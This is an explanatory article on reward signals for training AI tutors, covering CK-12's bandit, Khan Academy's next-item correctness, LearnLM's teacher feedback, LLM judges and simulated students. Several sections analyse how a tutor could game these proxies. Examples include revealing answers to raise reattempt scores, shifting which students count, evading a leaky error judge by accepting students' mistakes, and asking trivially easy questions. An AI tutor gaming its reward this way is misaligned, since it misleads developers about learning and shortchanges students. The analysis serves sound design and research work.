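The "mono-" hint's lead is also uncertain. Each ability estimate in the table has a margin of about 0.12 either way, so the difference of 0.107 could easily be chance. The paragraph's lead in reattempt correctness is much more certain. The system uses the combined reward only if it passes a statistical test, and otherwise uses reattempt correctness. On the published figures, a lead in reward this large would occur about 29 percent of the time if the two aids were equally good, which is above the 1 to 10 percent cut-offs the team considered. The system would therefore show students the paragraph, even though the "mono-" hint has the higher estimated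 reward.

Two of the four aids did worse than no help. Across the 1,336 biology questions in the analysis, a substantial number of aids did no better than asking the student to try again, although experts had written all this material and CK-12 had been refining its courses for more than ten years. On average, an aid raised reattempt correctness by 6.1 percentage points, the ability estimate by 0.030 and session success by 0.6 points. The trained system selected no help for between 2 and 7 percent of questions, depending on the type.

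### Noise against relevance

The ability estimate is closer to what the designers wanted, but it's a much harder quantity to learn from. For each biology question, the team measured the gap between the best and worst aid, and the variance, which shows how widely individual results scatter. A standard formula turns these into the number of students needed per aid to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level:

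n ≈ 15.7 × variance / gap²

| Measure | Average gap | Average variance | Students needed per aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reattempt correctness | 0.230 | 0.221 | about 66 |
| Ability estimate | 0.302 | 3.621 | about 620 |
| Session success | 0.042 | 0.084 | about 750 |

The figures for ability and session success are probably too low. When results are noisy, luck helps make one aid in a sample look best and another look worst, which exaggerates the gap between them. Schmucker and colleagues found significant differences between aids in reattempt correctness for 70.5 percent of questions, but in ability for only 11.0 percent and in session success for 10.9 percent.

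They also describe an earlier experiment in which Prihar and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to try to raise students' success on the next question. The experiment covered 2,923 questions but averaged 6.5 cases per aid, and the algorithm did only slightly better than random choice.

Plant and animal breeders face a similar choice when they want to improve a trait that is hard to measure. Their formula for indirect selection helps here. Let ρ be the correlation between the aids' true effects on the easy measure and their true effects on the target. Let h be the accuracy of a measure, meaning the correlation between the estimated and true effects of the aids. Choosing by the easy measure improves the target more when

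ρ × h(easy measure) > h(target)

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and, with 100 students per aid, the accuracy is 0.9 for the second try and 0.4 for ability. The second try is then the better reward, by 0.54 to 0.40, even though ability is the goal. With 1,000 students per aid, the accuracies rise to about 0.99 and 0.81, and ability is the better reward, by 0.81 to 0.59. More data can never raise the second try above 0.6, because the remaining error comes from measuring the second try instead of ability.

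A designer with little data therefore has a good reason to train on the short-term measure. That reason disappears once the platform grows and has more data, but the designer may keep using the measure anyway. Designers also rarely know ρ, and can estimate it only by collecting the long-term measure.

The CK-12 team trained four versions on all 1,336 biology questions, each with a different goal: reattempt correctness, ability, session success or the combined reward. Their results were almost identical, with estimated reattempt correctness between 66.0 and 66.6 percent and ability between 0.101 and 0.105. All four used the same fallback, so for many questions they chose aids by reattempt correctness, whatever their goal.

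The choice of reward mattered on the 178 questions where the aids had detectably different effects on ability. Training only on second-try correctness resulted in 67.2 percent of second tries being correct and an ability score of 0.250. Training only on ability lowered second-try correctness to 60.6 percent and raised ability to 0.332. Compared with training only on ability, the combined reward raised second-try correctness to 63.7 percent with no loss in measured ability.

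### Help that shows part of the answer

The trained system chose the lesson paragraph more often than any other aid. It picked the paragraph for more than half of the questions where students type the answer, the first letter for almost a third and a hint for only about 6 percent. For multiple-choice questions, the shares were 51 percent for the paragraph, 27 percent for removing an option and 11 percent for a hint.

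Some of this preference arises because certain aids make a second guess more likely to be right. A student who has just chosen a wrong option out of four has three left, so she has a one-in-three chance if she guesses. If the system removes another wrong option, her chance rises to one half. On a three-option question, removing another wrong option leaves only the right answer, and she gets full marks for the second try without knowing the answer. Giving the first letter similarly narrows the possible words, and a lesson paragraph can state the fact being tested.

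The ability term should limit this, because removing an option doesn't help the student with the next question. But the term has little influence wherever the system falls back on the second try.

These aids can still be useful for teaching. Schmucker and colleagues acknowledge that most CK-12 questions test recall, and rereading the passage is a sensible remedy for a forgotten fact. Giving the first letter may jog the student's memory, and she still has to produce the word. On a problem that requires several steps of reasoning, the equivalent hint would fill in a step, which is much more likely to take away the part worth practising. A correct reattempt earns the same reward whether the hint jogged the student's memory or she guessed the answer.

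### What the live test found

CK-12 randomly assigned practice sessions to the trained system or to random help, in April 2023 for biology and in June and July for the other five courses. Reattempt correctness was higher with the trained system in every course, by 4.0 percentage points in physics to 9.8 in biology. The ability estimate was higher by 0.052 to 0.193, and session success by 1.1 to 4.3 points. In biology, 71.2 percent of sessions with the trained system reached ten correct answers, compared with 67.6 percent with random help.

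The gains in ability are less certain than the gains on the second try. In physics and physical science, the published margins of error are wide enough that the ability gain could be due to chance.

Random help is also a weak baseline, because it includes the aids that do worse than no help. In an offline comparison on 1,175 biology questions, always showing the textbook paragraph gave reattempt correctness of 61.5 percent and ability of 0.089, compared with 67.3 percent and 0.112 for the trained system. The trained system was still better, but a good part of what it learned was that students do well when they can see the textbook.

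All these outcomes come from within a practice session. The study had no later test, so it can't show how much students remembered.

Schmucker and colleagues then asked whether the system should give different students different aids. A contextual bandit does this by replacing the average over all students with an average for students like this one:

a*(q, x) = argmax over a of E[r | q, a, x]

The variable x describes the student, such as her estimated ability, her response time or the number of questions she has answered. The team tested about 7,500 aids using data from 420,000 students. Personalising significantly improved reattempt correctness for three aids and ability for one. It did not significantly improve session success or the combined reward for any aid.

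For 8.0 percent of aids, the effect on the ability estimate varied with the student's current ability. But personalising helps only if the best aid differs between students. If a paragraph helps weak students a lot and strong students a little, and no other aid helps either group more, everyone should get the paragraph. Schmucker and colleagues suggest that CK-12 would gain more from writing better aids than from personalising, though personalising might help more with questions that require deeper understanding.

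The bandit can't score an aid that no student has seen. *Learning to Compare Hints* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a model trained on CK-12 logs to predict, given a question, its answer and two hints, which hint leads to better results. The model, which is close to a reward model for a chatbot, could also compare new hints on related subjects. It was most accurate when the better hint had the largest advantage, so its mistakes tended to be on pairs where the choice mattered least.

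### Next-item correctness at Khan Academy

Because Khanmigo writes its own replies, Khan Academy compares whole versions of the tutor.

On Khan Academy's site, an exercise is a set of questions on one skill, typically four or seven. Students can open a chat with Khanmigo while they work. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, define their main measure of success for these chats as follows. A student uses Khanmigo during an exercise, then attempts another item in the same exercise and the same session without Khanmigo's help. Next-item correctness is the percentage of such items that the student gets right:

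next-item correctness = next items right without Khanmigo / next items attempted without Khanmigo

Items on which the student uses Khanmigo again don't count in either number. If they did, a tutor could score close to 100 percent by giving away every answer. With those items excluded, giving away an answer raises the score only if it helps the student answer a new question without Khanmigo. The rule covers only Khanmigo's help, with no mention of the written step-by-step hints that students can also open on the site.

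Next-item correctness differs from CK-12's "next question correct", despite the similar name. Items in a Khan Academy exercise cover the same skill, so help with one item has a reasonable chance of improving the student's answer to the next.

People decide what to do with the results. Staff think of a change, check it on stored conversations, and then run it live against the current version for one to two weeks. They have changed the prompt, the underlying model and the information Khanmigo receives about the student. None of the paper's experiments updates a model's weights on students' answers.

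### Gains that reach or cross zero

Udeshi and colleagues report three experiments that raised next-item correctness.

| Change to the tutor | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Review of prerequisite skills, with a worked example | 2.74% | 0.28 to 5.20% |
| Summary of the student's recent attempts | 3.37% | −0.42 to 7.16% |
| Newer model (GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o) for the component that checks the maths | 3.41% | 0.00 to 6.82% |

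The first change applies when, for example, a student working on two-digit multiplication writes that she doesn't know how to start. The old version asks her for 30 × 40. The new version works through 23 × 14 in full, splitting both numbers and adding the four products, then invites her to try her own problem. Because the new version adds both a review and a worked example, the test can't separate their effects. A complete example also gives the student a pattern to copy on the next item.

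Only this change has an interval entirely above zero. The interval for the newer model touches zero, and the one for the attempt summary extends slightly below it, although the paper lists that result under significant changes.

Khan Academy's decision rule explains how such results can still count as successes. In *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor* (2026), Khan Academy says that it adopts a change when its "chance to win" is above 95 percent and no other important measure gets worse. The documentation of GrowthBook, the testing platform Khan Academy uses, defines chance to win as the probability that the new version is better. A 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side, but this rule allows up to a 5 percent chance that the new version is worse, so a change can pass even if its interval extends below zero. The interval for the attempt summary implies a chance to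 win of about 96 percent. Khan Academy reports 97.5 percent, which is also above the threshold.

This standard is reasonable for a product team, because little harm results if the summary of past attempts turns out to do nothing. It's a weaker basis for estimating how much the tutor has improved, because chance helps some changes pass. Given the uncertainty in the attempt-summary test, a change needs an estimated gain of about 3.2 percent to pass. A change with a true effect of 1 percent can therefore pass only if chance makes its estimated gain more than three times its true effect. GrowthBook also warns that stopping a test when the results look favourable produces more false successes.

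Udeshi and colleagues report more than 40 experiments in five months and a cumulative gain of 10 percent in next-item correctness. Khan Academy's own account puts the gain at six percentage points. Neither source shows how the total was calculated. The three gains in the table compound to 9.8 percent, and the two that Khan Academy's account includes add up to 6.1, so both totals may come from combining separate tests. If so, they include the luck that helped each winning version in its test. Running the original tutor beside the current one for two weeks would measure the total gain more reliably.

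Some large changes in the tutor's behaviour came with no reported gain in next-item correctness. When Khanmigo's main model went from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, it gave away the final answer 97 percent less often, as measured by Khan Academy's language-model judge. Telling the tutor how well the student had mastered the skill cut giveaways by 55 percent. The paper lists only significant changes for these experiments, and next-item correctness isn't among them. Giveaways may have been too rare to affect the average, or a student who sees one answer may do about as well on the next item as one who works it out. Either way, designers who want a tutor to withhold answers can't rely on rewarding next-item correctness to produce that behaviour.

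### What next-item correctness leaves out

The score counts only students who try the next item alone, and the tutor can influence which students do. Suppose 100 students finish a chat with version A of a tutor. Sixty try the next item alone and 42 get it right, which is 70 percent. Version B leaves ten of the weaker students among those 60 so unsure that they open the chat again, though three of them would have been right on their own. This leaves 50 students who try alone, and 39 succeed, which is 78 percent. The score rises by eight points even though fewer students get the next item right by themselves. Reporting successes as a share of everyone who got help, 42 and 39 percent here, would show this decline, but it would also penalise a tutor whose students had finished for the day.

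Changes in the mix of students can also affect the reward. Khan Academy's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because students who practise in the holidays do so by choice. A training loop that compared December's logs with November's would wrongly attribute that improvement to the tutor. Testing two versions of the tutor at the same time avoids this error.

Most of the experiments also assign versions by conversation, so the same student may get the old tutor on one problem and the new one on the next. This yields more data, but it can't detect a benefit that builds up over several conversations. A tutor that taught students to check their own work might look no better than the other version, because the students would use that habit with both.

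The metric's largest omission is that it doesn't measure whether learning lasts. Khan Academy calls it "a direct measure of independent learning transfer", which is too strong, because a student can get the next item right by repeating steps she still has in mind. Udeshi and colleagues more cautiously call it near transfer and a leading indicator. Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations*, found that students who engaged more deeply with the tutor did better on the next item, and said that transfer to more distant tasks still needed research.

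Khan Academy doesn't rely on this metric alone. Its chief learning officer, Kristen DiCerbo, places it at the most fine-grained end of a range of signals in an interview (Weiss, 2026, *Kristen's Corner Winter 2026*). The number of skills that students bring to "proficient" is at the broader end. DiCerbo says that students who average two more proficient skills a week make significant yearly gains on test scores. That measure takes longer to collect and is harder to trace to one change in a chatbot, the same trade-off CK-12 faced.

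### If an optimiser made the decision

CK-12 already lets an algorithm choose which aid to show, but people wrote all the aids, so the worst it can do is show a useless definition or too much of an answer. At Khan Academy, people write the versions and also pick the winner. If an algorithm instead trained the chatbot's weights on next-item correctness, people would neither write the replies nor choose among them, and the tutor could learn any reply that makes students more likely to get the next item right.

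People currently judge whether a change improves the tutor, and a formula would have to replace that judgement. In one test, Khan Academy reduced the guidance that the maths-checking component passed to Khanmigo. Answer giveaways fell by 85.5 percent, but cognitive engagement, which measures how actively students take part, also fell by 18 percent. The team concluded that students who no longer got the answer were asking for it more often, and that the tutor was working more as intended. An optimiser that had to keep engagement from falling would have rejected the change. One that maximised a weighted sum of the two measures would have accepted or rejected it depending on the weights.

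*The Assistance Dilemma* uses simulated students to compare rewards that resemble the two measures in this section, which gives some idea of what such training would do. One reward, an extreme form of reattempt correctness, tests the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor can raise its reward by stating the solution. The paper's own reward tests the student on a new problem of the same kind with the tutor's words hidden, which is stricter than next-item correctness. Stating the solution no longer raises the reward under this test.

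A small model trained on the stricter reward, with no separate rule against giveaways, still handed over the solution in 61 percent of conversations. With rules that penalised giveaways and factual errors, the rate was 31 percent. The simulated student improved by nearly the same amount in both cases, so rewarding improvement alone did little to discourage giveaways. The same may be true of rewarding real students' correctness on the next item, which seemed to change little when Khanmigo stopped giving answers away.

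Training also eliminated the tutor's useful habit of asking the student to work independently, because the benefit of withdrawing help comes over several problems and the reward covered only one. A reward based on next-item correctness has the same limitation. However, the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, although the reward did not include this, so a reward based on later answers can also encourage good teaching.

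The amount of data needed is another obstacle. Khan Academy's test of the attempt summary used 608,000 conversations and still couldn't rule out an effect of zero. Comparing 20 versions with the same precision would take about six million conversations, and a model that writes its own replies has far more than 20 options. In practice, an optimiser would need a reward model to estimate the reward for replies with too little data.

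On many platforms, students often leave without answering another question, so there is no later answer to use as a reward. Chang and colleagues wanted their system to learn from Dutch students' exercise results, but only about one conversation in five led to practice the same day. They trained it on a language model's score of the conversation instead. In the live test, the system did not significantly raise the share of students who went on to practise. With so many results missing, a tutor rewarded only for later answers learns mainly from students who were willing to keep working, and it isn't trained to encourage the others to continue.

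Khan Academy limits these problems by relying less on the measure. A few dozen changes, each based on a teaching idea, are less likely to raise the score through chance or a loophole than the millions of replies tried in a training run. An organisation that wants to go further could keep later answers in the reward, set hard limits on giving away answers and making errors, count the students who drop out of the measure, and keep a separate test out of training.

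## Teachers' judgments as a reward

A teacher can judge a reply even if the student logged off right after reading it, so teachers can cover the many conversations that can't be judged by the student's later answers. They also notice things that the other signals don't capture. In the algebra example, only the teacher noted that the girl never explained why the 4 gets multiplied as well.

### Five kinds of feedback

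| What the teacher does | What the developer gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two replies | a preferred and a rejected reply to the same message | time to read the conversation and both replies |
| Scores a reply or conversation against a rubric | a number for each criterion | more time, since each criterion needs its own judgment |
| Edits a draft reply | the edited version as the preferred reply, the draft as the rejected one | little beyond the supervision itself |
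| Accepts or rejects a suggestion | a 1 or a 0 | seconds |
| Labels transcripts | examples of particular teaching moves or mistakes | hours of expert work in advance |

Teachers' comparisons and edits fit the Bradley–Terry formula directly because they provide pairs, which students' ratings usually don't. Rubric scores have to be weighted and combined into one reward. Labelled transcripts can be used to train another model to recognise the same moves in other transcripts.

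Teachers can accept or reject a hint quickly, but the decision alone doesn't show why. Vanacore and colleagues describe a study by Pardos and Bhandari in which experts checked hints from GPT-3.5 before students saw them. The experts discarded 25 to 47 percent of the hints, depending on the topic. A model trained only on those decisions would have to infer whether a rejected hint was wrong, confusing or too generous.

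Expert time is expensive, and *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) lists this expense among its method's main limitations. Google's LearnLM team collected 4,306 expert assessments for the paper to compare five models.

### What human tutors changed in LearnLM's drafts

The UK classroom trial of LearnLM shows what a model might learn from teachers' edits. Seventeen qualified teachers supervised the AI tutor and could change any message before a student saw it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the teachers sent 74.4 percent of the tutor's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The median change was 59 characters, and the most common was one character, almost always an emoji that the teacher deleted or changed.

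The LearnLM team used these edits to check the model's quality. The edits would also make attractive training data, because each one pairs a draft with a version that a teacher was willing to send.

But 44.3 percent of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM was still asking Socratic questions after the student had lost patience. One tutor described the model questioning a child further about a correct answer when the child just wanted to go. A model trained on these edits would learn to stop asking sooner. That might keep students from giving up, or it might remove the question that makes them explain their reasoning. The trial didn't compare the edited messages with the original drafts, so either is possible. When a teacher edits a message because the student is impatient, the reward partly reflects that impatience, as it does with students' own ratings.

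Another 19.5 percent of the edits changed the tone or persona. Tutors liked to greet students they had helped before, but LearnLM's prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions. A model trained to imitate such greetings would learn to welcome students back even when it had no record of them. The developer would have to give the model the same information the tutors had, or leave the greetings out of the training data.

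Approvals are harder to interpret than edits. At the end of the trial, 82.4 percent of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several students at once. A tutor running several chats has a reason to prefer drafts that need no work, so a reward for approval could favour messages that are good enough to send over messages that start a longer and more useful exchange. The team's search found just five factual errors, but it covered only the messages that tutors had changed, so it would have missed errors in drafts that a busy tutor approved unchanged.

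### Why Google stopped defining good teaching

The LearnLM team first tried to collect examples of good teaching from people. For *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), it recruited learners and teaching experts through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and recorded 100 conversations between them. Each learner picked an educational YouTube video and had 45 minutes to master its content with the expert's help.

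Perczel and colleagues describe these learners as contractors impersonating students. They were paid, but they had real material to learn, and the problems that the LearnLM team reports mostly have other causes:

- Both sides sent messages whenever they liked, so a student's question could arrive in the middle of the tutor's explanation.
- They discussed their payment and the study's website.
- Human tutors talked about their own feelings and experiences, which an AI tutor shouldn't imitate.
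- Some of the experts were not very good at tutoring by chat.

The team dropped this data after the second of five versions of its model. It relied instead on dialogues generated by language models and a small number of conversations written with teachers. The teachers' examples mainly taught the model style, such as when to pause and how to encourage a student, while the generated dialogues mainly taught it to find and correct mistakes.

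In this first report, the team considered reinforcement learning the most promising approach but did not yet use teachers' preferences as a reward. It expected teachers to disagree, because several replies can be equally good at the same point in a lesson. Its evaluation supports that concern. Experts, typically three per message, judged whether the AI tutor's messages showed qualities such as explaining a concept or guiding the student. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.36 for the team's model and 0.33 for Gemini 1.0.

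A simplified calculation shows what 0.36 could mean for a reward. Suppose every message has a correct label, half the correct labels are "yes", and each teacher independently gets 80 percent right. Two teachers then agree this often:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Agreement by chance alone would be 0.50, so alpha is about (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. A majority vote of three such teachers is right about 90 percent of the time, with half as many errors as a single teacher at three times the cost.

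Voting only helps if teachers make random errors around a shared standard, and for some qualities they had hardly any. Agreement among teachers (alpha) was about 0.66 for explaining concepts and for keeping students engaged, but 0.02 for monitoring students' motivation. A reward model trained on the motivation labels would have almost nothing consistent to learn.

By December 2024, the team had changed its approach. In *LearnLM* (2024), the team reports that feedback from schools, companies and other organisations had convinced it that ideal tutoring was "prohibitively difficult to define". What suits one age group, subject or culture may be wrong for another. The team therefore let the teacher or developer define good tutoring in a system instruction, a text that the model receives before the conversation begins. An instruction might tell the model not to reveal answers, or to move to the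 next topic after the student gives three correct answers.

Including the instruction in the reward model's input helps when teachers disagree. Suppose one teacher wants an AI tutor to confirm correct answers at once, and another wants it to ask for an explanation first. If raters are evenly split between these views, the two replies get the same reward, and training favors neither. With the instruction included, the first reply can score higher under one instruction and the second under the other.

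Each training conversation began with a different instruction, and raters labelled how closely the model's replies followed it. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which guided reinforcement learning. They found this significantly more effective than imitation alone, because the labels captured subtle differences in how a model followed an instruction over a long conversation.

However, the raters judged how well the model followed teachers' instructions, so the model is rewarded for carrying out even a poor instruction well. Educators and teaching experts had a larger role in evaluation. They played students in 49 scenarios, and a separate group of experts reviewed the transcripts. The reviewers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, by an average of 13 percent.

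Google has since added the teaching data to the same training stages as Gemini's other data, and Google Cloud now says LearnLM's improvements are available directly in Gemini.

### Expert decisions in Tutor CoPilot

Expert judgment can also improve teaching without being used as a reward. For *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2023), experts annotated 700 real tutoring conversations with the student's error, a strategy for addressing it and the purpose of that strategy. GPT-4's replies were 76 percent more preferred when the model was given these decisions than when it was not. Replies based on random decisions were far worse than those based on the experts' decisions, so the benefit came from choosing a strategy that fitted the student.

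In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave human tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that tutors students by online chat, a button that applies this method. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press the button to see three suggested replies, then edit them, ask for new ones or choose a different strategy.

In spring 2024, the researchers randomly gave about half of 783 tutors access to the tool. The tutors worked with 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern US. Students whose tutors had access were 4 percentage points more likely to master the lesson's topic, as measured by an "exit ticket" they had to pass before moving on. For students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was as much as 9 points. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. The researchers cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a conventional coaching programme.

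This is good evidence that expert decisions, passed through a model, can help students in the short term, but weaker evidence of lasting learning. The researchers had planned to use a year-end maths test as their main outcome, but students kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. They estimate that a full year of access might raise scores on that test by only 0.024 SD. Human tutors also made the final choice, so the trial doesn't show how an AI tutor trained on the same decisions would do alone.

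The trial also shows how easily a developer can lose useful feedback. Tutors clicked on the tool more than 2,000 times, about once per session, but the logs didn't distinguish clicks that opened it from clicks that switched to another strategy. The clicks therefore couldn't be used to label suggestions as accepted or rejected.

### A few labels for many messages

Wang and colleagues also examined whether the tool had changed how tutors taught, which required classifying more than 350,000 messages. They had GPT-4 suggest labels for a random sample of 3,000, corrected the labels by hand, and then trained small models on them to classify the rest.

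Khan Academy does something similar with LLM judges, language models that score messages against written criteria. Experts label a sample, and developers adjust the judge to match them. Udeshi and colleagues report how closely three of these judges match people's labels:

| What the judge looks for | F1 | Real cases missed | False alarms | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student takes an active part | 0.83 | 17% | 8% | 0.75 |
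| The AI tutor gives away the final answer | 0.77 | 29% | 3% | 0.68 |
| The AI tutor makes a mathematical error | 0.61 | 41% | 5% | 0.54 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last column is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. It shows the fraction of a reward or penalty that remains when a judge assigns it instead of a perfect observer.

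Udeshi and colleagues don't use these judges' scores as a training reward in the experiments they describe. Suppose a developer did, and subtracted one point whenever the maths judge flagged a reply. A reply with an error would lose 0.59 points on average, because the judge misses 41 percent of errors. A correct reply would lose 0.05 on average. An error would therefore lower the reward by 0.54 points on average instead of 1. If an incorrect reply gained 0.7 points from another part of the reward, perhaps because agreeing with the student kept the conversation lively, training would favour it.

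False alarms cause more trouble when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 replies contain an error, the judge catches about 12 of them and also flags about 49 correct replies. Four out of five penalties then go to correct replies. An AI tutor could avoid many of these penalties by saying less about the mathematics.

If the judge missed errors at random, a developer could nearly double the penalty to compensate, and the reward would still favor fewer errors. But a judge is likely to miss some kinds of error more often than others. Khan Academy's judge has to catch an AI tutor that states something false, rejects a student's correct work or accepts a student's mistake. Suppose, for simplicity, that half of all errors are false statements, of which the judge catches 95 percent, and half are accepted mistakes, of which it catches 23 percent. The overall miss rate is still 41 percent, but training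 then removes nine tenths of the false statements and none of the accepted mistakes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 50 | 5 |
| Accepted mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the judge catches | 59 | 16 |
| Share of errors it misses | 41% | 70% |

The judge would report that errors had fallen by about 72 percent, when they had really fallen by 45 percent. In nearly all the remaining errors, the AI tutor would be agreeing with a student's mistake.

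Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for the judges' known error rates. This works for comparing averages as long as those rates stay the same, but training on a judge's scores is likely to change the rates. A developer would need new expert labels after each round of training, so using a judge reduces the need for teachers but doesn't eliminate it.

The wording of the criteria matters too. In its first report, the LearnLM team tested its models with a judge instructed to treat confirming a correct answer as giving the answer away. Used as a reward, that rule would train an AI tutor never to tell students they were right.

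### Teachers' scores and students' learning

Teachers notice improvements that learners miss. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, experts and learners judged the same conversations with successive versions of Google's model. The experts' average score for accuracy rose from 0.74 for the first version to 0.93 for the fifth, and their score for teaching quality from 0.57 to 0.94. Learners' rating of how often the AI tutor was correct rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, and their overall rating from 0.79 to 0.82. A reward based on those learners' ratings would have given the developers little reason to fix the errors.

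Educators may lose some of this advantage when they play the student. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, educators who played students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, but experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini. One participant said that "as a lazy student" they would have loved ChatGPT-4o, but that as a tutor they thought it was "not good at all". The 2024 evaluation had a similar split between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rankings call for caution because Google compared its own models with competitors' using its own scenarios and rubric, though the educators didn't know which model was which. A developer who wants teachers' professional judgment should probably have them read transcripts instead of playing students.

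Experts can be wrong about what helps students. Many of the aids that CK-12's experts wrote did no better than asking the student to try again. Udeshi and colleagues say their intuition often failed to match the results of live experiments, although they were designing a product rather than teaching a class. A rubric may make this problem harder to see, because teachers who share a mistaken belief can still agree on a score.

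*LearnLM* acknowledges that it's unclear how well high scores on its rubric translate into learning. The same team's later trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), measured learning with an independently written maths test. Over eight weeks, classes that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons gained 0.258 SD more than classes with ordinary lessons.

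In the same trial, 76.4 percent of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and only 2.1 percent gave direct solutions, a style of teaching that experts tend to reward. But the trial compared ordinary teaching with lessons that combined Gemini with pair work, class discussion and plans written by teachers, so the gain can't be credited to the questions or to any training on human preferences. The team plans to link particular tutoring moves to learning in future trials.

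A platform like CK-12 could test teachers' judgment more easily. It already has data on how thousands of students did after receiving randomly assigned hints. It could show teachers two of those hints, ask which one helped more, and compare their answers with the results. The developer would then know which teachers to trust, and on which kinds of question, when there are no results to check against.

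## Predicted and simulated students as a reward

Teachers' time is expensive, and many students leave before giving the next answer. Reinforcement learning makes this shortage of feedback worse because it compares several replies to the same student at the same moment, and a real student can respond to only one of them before that moment passes. Even a modest training run that tried eight replies to each of 1,000 problems over 50 rounds would need 400,000 conversations.

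Many of those replies would also be bad, because a tutor in training has to produce bad replies before it can learn to avoid them. Giving students bad replies is hard to justify when they are children with schoolwork to do. Perczel and colleagues describe even testing a tutor on real students as hard to scale and ethically problematic.

Developers therefore often use a model in place of the student. The simplest is a predictor, which gives only the probability that the student's next answer will be right. A simulated student is a language model that also writes the student's messages and answers. Developers can run either one from the same starting point thousands of times. Adak and colleagues found simulated students in 14 of the 88 studies they coded, while only 10 directly measured what people had learned.

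### Scoring replies by the predicted answer

Scarlatos and colleagues' small model became a worse teacher when it imitated human tutors, but they got much better results by rewarding it for students' predicted answers. They used MathDial, a public set of tutoring dialogues about maths word problems. For each tutor turn they collected four candidate replies: the human tutor's reply, one from GPT-4o with instructions on good teaching, and one from each of two small Llama models with only a generic prompt. They included the weaker models partly because this kind of training needs bad examples as well as good ones.

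A knowledge-tracing model then estimated how likely the student was to answer correctly after each candidate reply. Such models use a student's past answers to estimate what the student knows and how likely the next answer is to be correct. Older versions work from a list of right and wrong answers. This one, LLMKT, is a language model that takes the dialogue, the candidate reply and a list of the skills involved as input. It estimates the student's grasp of each skill and combines the estimates into one probability.

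LLMKT had an AUC of 0.76 on dialogues it had not seen. This means that if you pick one turn where the student answered correctly and one where the student didn't, LLMKT gives the first a higher probability of a correct answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the two turns usually come from different students and different questions, so a predictor could do well by recognising hard questions and weak students. The AUC doesn't measure whether LLMKT can tell which of four replies would work best for one student, which is what it has to do in training.

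Predicted correctness alone would favour oversimplified replies, so GPT-4o also graded each one. It checked whether the reply was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the mistake, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student, then gave an overall grade from 1 to 10. The score of a reply is

s = λ · y + (1 − λ) · r

Here y is LLMKT's probability of a correct answer, r is GPT-4o's overall grade rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, which the team set to 0.5. The team made a preference pair from any two candidates whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and discarded those with smaller differences as noise. This left 9,662 pairs for training.

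### Direct preference optimisation

Pairs like these could train a reward model, which could then guide reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the tutor's weights on the pairs themselves. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β · log[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Here a is the preferred reply and b is the rejected one. As before, x is the conversation so far, π is a reply's probability under the tutor being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the tutor's frozen starting copy. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

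This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β · log(π/π₀) in place of the reward model's score. A reply's score now measures how much more probable training has made it. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ is one half. To raise σ to two thirds, training has to multiply the odds of a over b by 4 if β is 0.5, and by about 1,000 if β is 0.1. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so over 30 words a factor of 1,000 comes to only about 26 percent per word. Scarlatos and colleagues used 0.1 because they found that the tutor had to move this far from its starting point before predicted correctness would rise.

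The team first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then trained it further with DPO. DPO takes little compute because all the scoring happens beforehand. But the new replies the tutor produces as it changes are never scored, so a bad habit that appears during training can go uncorrected.

### Smaller questions, higher scores

On test dialogues, LLMKT predicted an average 0.65 chance that students would answer correctly after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained tutor's overall grade was 9.37, practically the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. Training had the intended effect on the predicted chance of a correct answer, but this is weak evidence about real students because LLMKT provided both the training reward and the test predictions. Adak and colleagues list this circularity among the hazards of simulation.

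One of the dialogues shows how the score went up. In the problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what Chloe paid.

| Reply from | What it does | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | points out that the strawberries cost money, says to try again | 0.33 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | works out the profit on a half dozen, asks for the total profit | 0.59 | 10 |
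| Trained tutor | asks what 50 divided by 2 is | 0.84 | 10 |

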